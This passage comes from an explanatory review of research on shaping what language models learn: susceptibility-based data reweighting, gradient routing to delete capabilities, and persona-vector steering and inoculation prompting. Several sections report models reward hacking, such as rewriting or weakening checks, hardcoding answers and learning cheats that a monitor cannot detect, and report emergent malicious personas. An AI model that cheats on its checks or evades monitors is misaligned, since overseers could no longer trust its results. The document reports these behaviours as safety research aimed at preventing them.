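Bushnaq argued that unintended goals will often win because they achieve a lower loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think a shortcut could win even with a higher loss, and even if the data single out the intended behaviour as the best. They think human values are especially vulnerable to this, because a model needs to represent many exceptions and fine distinctions to follow them properly, and a rule of thumb that works in most cases is simpler.

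However, developers train networks by gradient descent, which doesn't sample from the posterior. It may still tend to find the solutions that the posterior favours, but this is still a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple, general solution and later settled on a more complex one that memorised the training data. This matches the formula if more training steps have a similar effect to more examples. The simple solution was the one that generalised, so a bias towards simplicity isn't always harmful.

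### Susceptibilities

A solution's complexity, λ, depends on the training data, so developers could in principle discourage a solution by choosing data that make it more complex. They can find such data using susceptibilities, which measure how much a small reweighting of the training data changes an internal structure. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities in *Structural Inference* as a way to interpret language models.

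Researchers begin by sampling many weight settings close to the trained ones. For each setting, they record a number φ that describes some part of the model, such as how much the loss rises when only the weights of one attention head vary. They also record the loss ℓ_x on each training example *x*. The susceptibility of φ to that example is

χ_x = −Cov(φ, ℓ_x − *L*)

where *L* is the average loss over all examples and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Giving an example more weight shifts the posterior towards settings that do well on it. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average rises, and χ_x is positive. One set of samples therefore gives an estimate for every example, and researchers don't have to retrain the model thousands of times to see what each example does.

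### Working backwards to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse this calculation. They start with a change they want in the model and work out which change in the data should produce it. For small changes, they treat the response as linear:

*d*μ = χ *dh*

Here *dh* lists the changes in the weight of each part of the training data, *d*μ lists the resulting changes in the structures they measure, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. The data change they want is *dh* = χ† *d*μ. The pseudo-inverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect.

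The table illustrates this with an invented case that has two solutions and two types of training example. Each number is the change in a solution's λ per unit of extra weight on one type of example, where one unit doubles that type's weight.

| | Type 1 examples | Type 2 examples |
|---|---|---|
| λ of the intended solution | +2 | +1 |
| λ of the shortcut | +1 | +3 |

Suppose developers want to lower the first λ by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1. Solving 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ = −0.1 and *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ = 0.1 gives *h*₁ = −0.08 and *h*₂ = 0.06, so they would give type 1 examples 8% less weight and type 2 examples 6% more. Only adding type 2 examples would make both the shortcut and the intended solution more complex.

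The calculation is much less useful when the two solutions respond to data in nearly the same way. If the second row were +2 and +1.1, the answer would be *h*₁ = −1.05 and *h*₂ = 2. Type 1 examples would need a negative weight, and type 2 examples triple their original weight. There is little reason to trust the linear formula for changes this large. Such cases may be common in alignment, because an honest model and one that imitates honesty could respond almost identically to most training examples.

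### Speeding up or preventing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. They measured the susceptibility of each of the 16 heads to each token in a large sample of the training text. One pattern in these measurements linked repeated sequences in the text to the model's induction circuit.

They then trained new models in which the tokens that matched this pattern most strongly counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual in the loss, with four models for each weight. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed sooner and matched repeated text more strongly. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three.

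The altered models were somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Wang and Murfet compared one model for each weight. The model with normal weights had the lowest loss, and the model trained without the repeated patterns had the highest. Removing those patterns also changed how the heads responded to other kinds of token, such as numbers and parts of words.

This experiment confirms that the calculation can pick out data that matter for a known circuit. But Şahin and colleagues' simple rule had a similar effect in a much larger model, so susceptibilities would be more useful for structures for which nobody can write such a rule.

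### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The second experiment comes closer to the problem of underdetermination. Small transformers learned to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. For example, "(())" is correct and "((()" is not. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but nests them incorrectly, such as "))((". A model could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting each type of parenthesis. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and a model that only counts accepts them.

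Wang and Murfet started with 30 trained models, some of which had learned each rule. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings, then compared the three models that were best at rejecting the omitted strings with the three that were worst. Two types of string stood out:

- **"Almost nested" strings** would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. The measurements suggested that adding them would make the nesting rule more complex relative to the counting rule.
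- **"Almost equal" strings** have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and closing parentheses tend to run ahead of opening ones. The measurements suggested that these would make the counting rule relatively more complex.

The researchers generated thousands of new strings of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrect strings in the training data. They then trained 100 models on each version.

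| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both changes shifted the results in the predicted direction. The two rules agree on all the added strings, so the new data didn't show which rule was right. By contrast, moving the coin in some CoinRun training levels helped because the agent then saw cases where its two possible goals differed. Developers often can't supply such cases for a highly capable system, so a method that works without them would be very useful.

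The stronger result, however, was for the counting rule. Developers who wanted the nesting rule would have got, at best, an improvement from 31.0% to 49.7%, which is far from reliable. The "almost equal" strings also worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet had expected. They were supposed to make the counting rule more complex, but they lowered λ for both rules, and much more for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for the linear formula, since they had removed about two-thirds of the original incorrect strings to make room for the "almost equal" ones.

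### A test on a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are correct. The researchers measured this bias with a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one. The better answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the easy pairs, and the worse answer is in the hard pairs.

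Researchers calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's losses on the benchmark, then chose weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. After retraining with these weights, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. So the model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy barely changed. On a second benchmark, its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

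The new weights also had a serious side effect. Some questions in the benchmark sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and should be answered. On the easy pairs of this type, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs, apparently in part because the preferred answers were long. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without weakening the improvement on hard pairs.

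A more detailed target, with separate measurements for each type of question, largely avoided this side effect. But the gain on hard pairs was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on the second benchmark rose to 4.3 points.

The same weights also raised accuracy on hard pairs in other models, without any new measurements. The gain was 16.0 points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but only 2.8 points in a Llama model, which has a different design. Developers might therefore be able to calculate weights on a small model and use them on a larger one from the same family, at least for a simple bias like this one.

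The researchers again made changes too large for the theory to guarantee a result. About 5% of the training pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They treated the formula as a guide to the direction of the change and chose its strength by trial and error. They also measured success mainly on the benchmark they had used to calculate the weights, and consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings.

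### Can researchers trust and afford the measurements?

Baker and colleagues named sampling quality as the main limitation of their method, and the problem is harder in larger models. Ji and colleagues tested the standard sampling procedure on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. With the usual settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the model the researchers meant to study. Samples restricted enough to keep the predictions the same held almost no information about the data.

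Ji and colleagues therefore used a different procedure and compared its results with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified separately by switching components off and altering their outputs. Across 154 stages of training, when the loss became more sensitive to a component's weights, the component's effect on the model's answers also tended to grow, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But this was largely a trend across the whole model, so although the geometry of the loss carries some information about circuits, it may not be specific enough to show which one is forming.

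The measurements also take a lot of computation. In the induction experiment, they took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, while the computation needed to measure one version of the model grows only in proportion to its size. The measurements for the 9-billion-parameter reward model took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

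### Knowing what to aim for

Even a more efficient and accurate method would need a target. In the parentheses experiment, Wang and Murfet already had models that had learned each rule, and they knew which rule each model had learned. To steer a language model towards honesty and away from merely seeking approval, developers might need examples of both kinds of model and a reliable way to tell them apart. If they could already tell them apart, they would have solved much of the problem.

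The reward model experiment avoided this requirement by using losses on a benchmark as its target. That makes the method easier to apply, but it targets a pattern of outputs, and the researchers didn't identify which circuits had changed. The method also requires a benchmark on which the good and bad solutions give different answers. This is fairly easy for style, because someone can rewrite the same answer more plainly. It's much harder to write pairs of answers that differ only in whether the model giving them is honest for the right reasons.

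All these experiments also used data that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, a model's own actions determine part of the data it learns from, so weights that developers calculate at the start could soon be out of date. Wang and Murfet hope to adjust the data repeatedly as structures form, which would require new measurements throughout training.

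## How does gradient routing confine a capability to one part of a network?

Wang and Murfet had to measure a structure before they could calculate which data would encourage it. Gradient routing doesn't require that measurement, because developers choose in advance which part of the network will hold a capability. The developers still have to recognise some of the data that teach the capability.

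### How the masks work

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, limited which parts of a network each example can change. Their method has four steps:

1. Label some of the training data, for example by marking texts about virology.
2. Attach a mask to each example. The mask is a set of numbers that controls how strongly the example can change each part of the network.
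3. Let the whole network make its prediction as usual, then multiply the gradients by the mask on the way back.
4. After training, keep the chosen region, delete it or monitor it. Strong activity in the region could be a sign that the model is using the capability.

In its simplest form, the update to a weight θ_j after an example *x* is

θ_j ← θ_j − η *m*_j(*x*) ∂*L*(*x*)/∂θ_j

Here η is the step size and *m*_j(*x*) is the mask. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. A negative mask moves the weight in the direction that makes the model worse at the example.

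Cloud and colleagues' own rule is more general, because it puts the masks on the connections between a network's components. Training calculates derivatives backwards, starting from the loss. If *D*(*v*) is the derivative that reaches component *v*, then

*D*(*v*) = Σ_u α_vu(*x*) *D*(*u*) ∂*u*/∂*v*

The sum covers every component *u* that uses *v*'s output, and *D* is 1 at the loss. Setting α to 0 for a connection blocks the signal there, which can also change what earlier parts of the network learn.

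### One training step with two weights

Suppose a model's output is *a* + *b*, where *a* is a weight in the general part of the network and *b* is a weight in the removable part. Training on general text has already raised *a* to 2, and *b* is still 0. The model now trains on a labelled virology example whose correct output is 4, with the loss ½(*a* + *b* − 4)². The derivative is −2 for both weights, and the step size is 0.5.

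| | *a* | *b* | Output | Output after deleting *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After an ordinary step | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After a step with masks of 0 for *a* and 1 for *b* | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Deleting *b* after the masked step returns the model exactly to where it was before the step, whereas deleting it after the ordinary step leaves *a* with half of what the model learned. But the model also learns only half as much from the masked step, so routing can slow learning down.

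### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it from the list. They compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing images of 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and images of 5–9 to the last 16. The two groups are hard to separate because an autoencoder trained on one can reconstruct the other with little error. To check the split, they trained another network to reconstruct all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

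They then trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the learning from a single token, "California", to one number in the list that the model keeps for each token. After training, the other tokens most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Increasing that number while the model ran made it write about California.

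The researchers trained a small model on simple children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the 20% that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. They added spare neurons to the model, routed the learning from those stories into the spare neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. A few steps of further training on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

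When every forest story had a label, data filtering (training a model without the unwanted stories) was the hardest method to undo. Gradient routing removed more than filtering when some labels were missing, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. However, it also made models perform worse on the other stories, and this effect grew as the researchers routed more data. Cloud and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask, which made it hard to balance removal against general performance.

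The damage was easier to see in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion alone harmed the model well beyond virology. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two examples. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and only 0.03 above it on general text.

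### Absorption

The loss was still 0.17 above its original level on the unrouted virology tokens, so the deleted neurons had evidently held knowledge of more than the 20 routed tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, in which a region trained on labelled examples of a capability also takes up related learning from unlabelled data.

The two weights show how this could happen. Suppose two labelled examples have raised *b* to 1.5, and the model then trains on an unlabelled virology example, which can change both weights. The output is 3.5, so the error is only 0.5 and *a* rises by 0.25. If *b* had still been 0, the error would have been 2, and *a* would have risen by 1. Training changes *a*, the general part, less because *b*, the removable part, already supplies most of the increase in output that the example requires.

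Absorption matters because developers can't label every text. If a filter misses a virology text, the text trains the whole network as usual. With absorption, much of what the model learns from it goes into the region that developers will delete.

An older method, DEMix, provides some support for this explanation. It also gives each kind of data its own module, but only one module per layer is active for a given text. The forest module was therefore inactive on unlabelled forest stories and couldn't reduce the errors on them. Deleting it removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

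Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption more directly, using a variant called selective gradient masking. It applies masks to the gradients of the weights themselves, which disrupts the rest of training less than blocking signals between components. Each kind of data gets its own treatment:

- **Labelled as unwanted:** the whole network makes the prediction, but only the removable region changes.
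- **Labelled as wanted:** the removable region is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- **Unlabelled:** training proceeds as usual.

The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. The removable region was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted that region, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed at or below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label, and it was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny.

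These figures may be somewhat too low, because deleting part of a network can raise its loss by more than the removed knowledge explains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons, but not when they measured leakage.

They also measured how much each text would change each part of the network without masks. Spanish text changed the removable region much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the two languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained there.

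### Comparison with data filtering

The missing labels in these experiments were artificial. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic label, so articles labelled with other topics still contained some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

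The percentages in the table are compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology (higher is better) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on general knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
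| Training steps to relearn biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter. Both filtered models did better than the masked model on general knowledge, because they trained more on other topics in place of the removed articles. In the bilingual experiment, filtering could match masking at removing Spanish only if it caught every Spanish text, but filtering usually kept more of the model's English. Filtering is therefore the better choice when labels are nearly complete, and it is also simpler.

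Both methods resisted relearning far better than an unlearning method applied after training, whose effect disappeared after 50 steps of extra training on biology. The masked model might have resisted partly because it was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

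Masking also made the model bad at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. This is a problem for developers who want to keep the capability for trusted users. Looser masks reduced the penalty before the deletion to 30%, and the penalty after it was still 88%.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a version of gradient routing designed for selective access. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Text from one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, but updated the rest of the network only half the time. The researchers could then switch each module on or off, which gave 16 versions of the model from one training run.

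With complete labels, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering. So did LoRA, a simpler method in which the researchers trained small add-on modules for a filtered model. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM removed considerably more than filtering or LoRA, but the model without its modules still knew a lot about the removed subjects. It was as good at them as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering or LoRA.

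Roland and colleagues found that GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller GRAM models. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive later fine-tuning, or whether GRAM would work when the missing labels are not random. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

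Gradient routing also needs a region large enough to hold all the dangerous knowledge. Otherwise, as *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out, the model will have to store some of it elsewhere. Even with a large enough region, some dangerous knowledge may overlap so much with useful knowledge that no method can separate them.

### Can routing shape a goal?

The results so far concern knowledge. If developers delete a model's knowledge of virology, they want it to know less afterwards. If they delete an unwanted goal, however, the model will still act, and the rest of the network has to produce the right behaviour. Nobody knows how to locate a goal in a large network, so a way to choose its location in advance would be valuable.

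Cloud and colleagues tested behaviour in a simulation where an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. Some squares are supervised, and the agent can see which. If it ends an episode on an unsupervised square, the training process has no record of whether it reached the diamond or the ghost.

The researchers gave the agent's network one module for each destination. A supervised episode changed only the module for that episode's destination and trained the network to use it, while an unsupervised episode changed the whole network. After training, the researchers made the agent use only the diamond module. With 5% supervision, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. Agents trained with an ordinary penalty for reaching the ghost learned to avoid it when they were supervised,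 but went to it when it was nearby and they were unsupervised.

Of the routing experiments, this one is the most similar to CoinRun, because selecting a module changed which destination a competent agent pursued. But each module could have learned its own way of moving around the grid, so the experiment doesn't show that routing can separate a goal from skills that both goals share.

The grid agent's network had about 273,000 parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used routing against reward hacking in a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and return its answer with a program that checked it. It could get full reward by cheating, for example by rewriting the program. A monitor could detect only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always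 passes.

Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the model, one of them removable. Training on answers that the monitor flagged changed only the removable set, while training on all other answers changed both. The monitor never affected the reward. The researchers also trained the model on separate programming problems that didn't allow cheating, with the removable set switched off.

When the researchers instead penalised the answers that the monitor flagged, the model learned a cheat the monitor couldn't detect. In about 26% of its attempts, it deleted the rule against using a number twice. With routing, the complete model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts, but after the researchers deleted the removable set, it cheated in 1.6%, below the 4.7% rate before reinforcement learning. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage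 points more problems than before reinforcement learning. Without routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion.

These results suggest an answer to the worry that gradient descent will counteract any push away from a goal that scores better. Routing lets the complete model cheat and collect the reward, so the network outside the routed part is under less pressure to learn to cheat as well.

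The removable neurons held more than the one way of cheating the model had learned in training. On a different set of programming problems, the complete model cheated 39.6% of the time, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which it had never done in training. Deleting the neurons reduced this to 9.9%, slightly below the original model's rate of 11.5%. But in four of five tests with less familiar prompts, the complete model cheated about as often as the original, and deleting the neurons made it 3 to 7 points worse at the task.

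Absorption may not explain these results. The complete model already got full reward from the detectable cheat, so training did little to encourage the others, and undetectable cheating never became common. But in some simpler environments, undetectable cheating continued throughout training, and deletion still removed most of it. In one, a small model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor didn't detect "indeed". The removable neurons may have made such answers so likely that the rest of the network had little to learn from them. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, partly because they didn't find the clear difference in gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

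Another experiment used a 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on examples of coding work. Half of the examples involved cheating, and only 20% of those were labelled. On 99 new tasks, the routed model never cheated, even when told to, while a model trained only on the honest examples cheated on about 30% of tasks when told to. The difference is large, but each method had only one training run. Without instructions to cheat, most methods led to little cheating, and routing had no clear advantage. A model that ignores its instructions may also be undesirable for other reasons.

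Routing can fail in reinforcement learning if cheating is too successful. In one environment, the model cheated on every problem and so never produced the honest answers it needed to learn from. Useful skills can also form in the removable region and be lost when it is removed. Routing worked no better than inoculation prompting when Ward and colleagues allowed cheating on only half of the arithmetic problems.

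These experiments come closer to shaping a goal than any of the work on removing knowledge, but they test only whether a model cheats or which square it walks to, so they don't show that the remaining network has the intended goal. If the network had learned a second unwanted goal that no label identified, deleting the first would not remove the second.

Labels also have to distinguish the intended goal from the unwanted one at least some of the time. Ward and colleagues' monitor could detect one kind of cheating, and Cloud and colleagues could tell a diamond from a ghost in supervised episodes. In CoinRun, every successful training episode ended at both the coin and the wall, so nobody could have identified episodes in which the agent was pursuing the wall and routed them elsewhere.

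## Can a model's internal features be used to steer its training?

Gradient routing sends unwanted learning to a region of the model that developers can delete, but it needs labels on some of the training data. A trained language model may already represent the trait developers want to keep out, as GPT-4o represented a toxic character. Researchers have tried to use such representations to control what a model learns in later training.

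### A concept as a direction

A token's activations at one layer are a list of numbers. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, several thousand specify a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept corresponds to a direction in this space if activations lie further along that direction when the concept is present, and if pushing them further along it makes the concept more prominent in what the model writes.

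In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found such directions for character traits and called them persona vectors. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues summarise the recipe in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026):

1. Have a language model answer questions under instructions to act out a trait, such as "evil", and again under instructions to avoid it.
2. Use another model to discard answers that don't fit the instructions.
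3. Run the model under study on both sets of answers, and average its activations at each layer over all the answer tokens.
4. Subtract one average from the other, which gives *v* = *h̄*_trait − *h̄*_anti-trait.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for the others. The persona vector would be the difference, (2, 0), so only the first number would represent the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers then pick the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most.

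The subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two sets of answers, so a vector labelled "evil" may also contain other things.

### Removing the direction or adding to it

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept while the model trains. Researchers first find one or more directions that represent the concept. During fine-tuning, they subtract the part of the activations and gradients that lies along those directions (Riché, Tan and colleagues, *Inoculation Adapters*, 2026). For a single direction *v* of length 1, the activations *h* become *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. In the two-number example, (4, 5) would become (0, 5). After fine-tuning, the researchers stop subtracting and use the model normally.

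Preventative steering, from Runjin Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, instead adds the unwanted trait's vector *v* to the activations *h* at every training step, giving *h* + ε*v*, where ε sets the strength. The researchers stop adding the vector when training ends, and the model then shows less of the trait than it would after normal training.

Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on malicious answers, including one that recommended gaslighting and isolating people to make them more open-minded. Another model then rated how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. Steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3 after training on moderately malicious data, and from 91.7 to 33.3 after training on the most malicious data.

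Stronger steering blocked the trait almost completely, but it also blocked the learning of harmless behaviour. To measure this, the researchers rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters. Even at the moderate strength that gave the results above, a steered model learned to write only 50.8% of its text in capitals, compared with 99.4% for a model trained without steering.

The method also works much better for some traits than others. Steering against hallucination (making up facts) lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the original work on the method didn't test whether it affects a model's refusals of harmful requests.

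### Inoculation by prompt

Inoculation prompting aims for a similar effect without using the model's internal features. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they began every training example with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model reliably answered in English and still often used capitals.

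They used the same method against emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced its broad misbehaviour later, and the model still learned the narrow task. This worked on three datasets, one of which contained only strange tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Whether the instruction works depends on its meaning. When the training data contained insecure code, an instruction that mentioned errors in the code worked, but a similar one that only mentioned writing code didn't. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate invented characters with ways of answering. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it.

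Riché and colleagues report that inoculation prompting cut misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reward-hacking study. This figure measures the wider misbehaviour that resulted from the hacking, not the hacking itself.

### Where the gradient goes

It may seem odd that removing a trait and supplying it can have the same effect. A simplified model makes the reason clearer. Suppose the training answers show a trait at strength *t*. The model can produce the trait along the known direction, by an amount *a*, or in some other way, by an amount *b*. Researchers can supply an amount *s* from outside, and they can set *k* to 0 to remove the direction or leave it at 1. The loss is

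*L* = ½(*ka* + *s* + *b* − *t*)²

Gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to *k*(*t* − *ka* − *s* − *b*), and *b* in proportion to the same expression without the *k* in front. If *t* is 1 and the model starts with none of the trait, the initial pushes are:

| Training | Push on *a* | Push on *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 | +1 |
| Direction removed | 0 | +1 |
| Trait supplied at full strength (*s* = 1) | 0 | 0 |
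| Trait supplied at double strength (*s* = 2) | −1 | −1 |

Removing the direction disconnects *a* from the output, so changing *a* can't reduce the error. But the error is still there, and the model can reduce it in another way. Supplying the trait removes the error, which leaves nothing to learn. Supplying too much of the trait creates the opposite error, and training then pushes the model away from the trait.

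Whether removal works therefore depends on whether the model can fit the data without the trait. A model can learn to give bad advice about cars without becoming malicious in general, so removing a "malicious" direction may lead it to learn only the bad car advice. If the training answers are malicious, it can't fit them without some form of the trait. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath, argues that if a concept's direction is deleted from the gradient but the model needs the concept to fit the data, it will eventually find a new way to express it.

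*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that penalising selected internal features during fine-tuning suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass through the data. The misalignment returned with further passes, even when the researchers froze all the later layers. Their evidence suggests that it returned through other directions in the same layer.

In real training, Grant and colleagues calculated the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. A positive value means that training pushes towards the trait. On the most malicious data, the average cosine at the start of training was +0.0122 without protection, +0.0023 with inoculation prompts and −0.0214 with steering. These values are small because the gradient can point in thousands of other directions, but their signs and order match the simplified model, with prompting close to the third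 row and steering close to the fourth.

The losses also match the gradients. Inoculation prompts reduced the loss on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, because they made such answers more predictable. Steering at a strength of 2 instead raised the loss to 3.97. The loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, very near the point where the gradient along the vector changed sign. The total gradient must change sign where the loss is lowest, because the derivative of the loss with respect to steering strength is the gradient along the vector, summed over all tokens.

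Oversupplying the trait helps explain why steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 34.3 and trained it further on malicious data. Steering lowered the score to 2.1, while a single inoculation prompt lowered it by only 8.7 points on average. A model that already behaves maliciously probably doesn't become much more malicious when told to, so a prompt can't easily supply too much of the trait.

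To test whether the direction of the gradient causes these effects, the researchers altered it during training without changing the model's predictions. When they forced the part along the "evil" vector to push away from the trait, the evil score fell from 90.0 to 0.5. When they forced it towards the trait, a model trained on ordinary data scored 97.7, although this kind of change also made models much less coherent. But deleting that part of the gradient left the score at 89.6, so the model must have learned the trait through other directions.

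The gradient along the vector doesn't fully explain how either steering or inoculation prompting protects the model. When the researchers deleted that part of the gradient, steering still held the evil score to 43.2, compared with 23.6 with the full gradient. The deletion made no real difference to how well inoculation prompting worked, so inoculation prompting must work mainly through other directions.

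### Does internal access add anything?

If a sentence in a prompt works as well as a steering vector, developers have little reason to look inside the model. Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine experiments, each with one trait the model should learn and another it should not. On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs among existing methods, and concept ablation did worse, but results varied widely between experiments and the uncertainty was large. In Grant and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, prompting reduced the evil score to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8.

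Prompting, however, works only if the model will show the unwanted trait when asked. Riché and colleagues tested three cases where it wouldn't. One model couldn't yet use a cipher, another refused to produce hate speech, and a third hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Prompting was among the worst methods in these tests. Concept ablation did slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of the three.

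The researchers' own method worked in all three tests. They first train a small add-on module, which they call an inoculation adapter, to show only the unwanted trait. They keep it attached, with its weights fixed, while they train a second module on the main task, and then discard it. In the cipher test, all the French in the training data was written in cipher, but the model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher.

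This suggests that access to the weights can help even when nobody understands what is inside them. Researchers can train an adapter on examples of the trait without finding the direction that represents it. However, the simplest version of the method kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did.

Inoculation prompting can also leave the trait in the model, where later prompts can trigger it. Riché and colleagues found that instructions resembling the inoculation prompt, or instructions with the opposite meaning, could bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could make it broadly misaligned again. The simplest inoculation adapters left fewer and much weaker triggers of this kind. In reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt can also lead the model to try the unwanted strategy more often.

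Researchers can also use a model's internals to predict the effect of steering before training. By measuring gradients in the original model, Grant and colleagues predicted that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but that the "sycophancy" vector would not protect against evil. Training confirmed both predictions. At a steering strength of 5, the "evil" vector reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while the "sycophancy" vector reduced the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The method isn't completely reliable, because the gradients also suggested that steering would work for hallucination, where it barely helped.

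### Features as a training signal

Goodfire has also used internal features to decide what training rewards. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3, a model from Google with 12 billion parameters. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations. The method has four steps:

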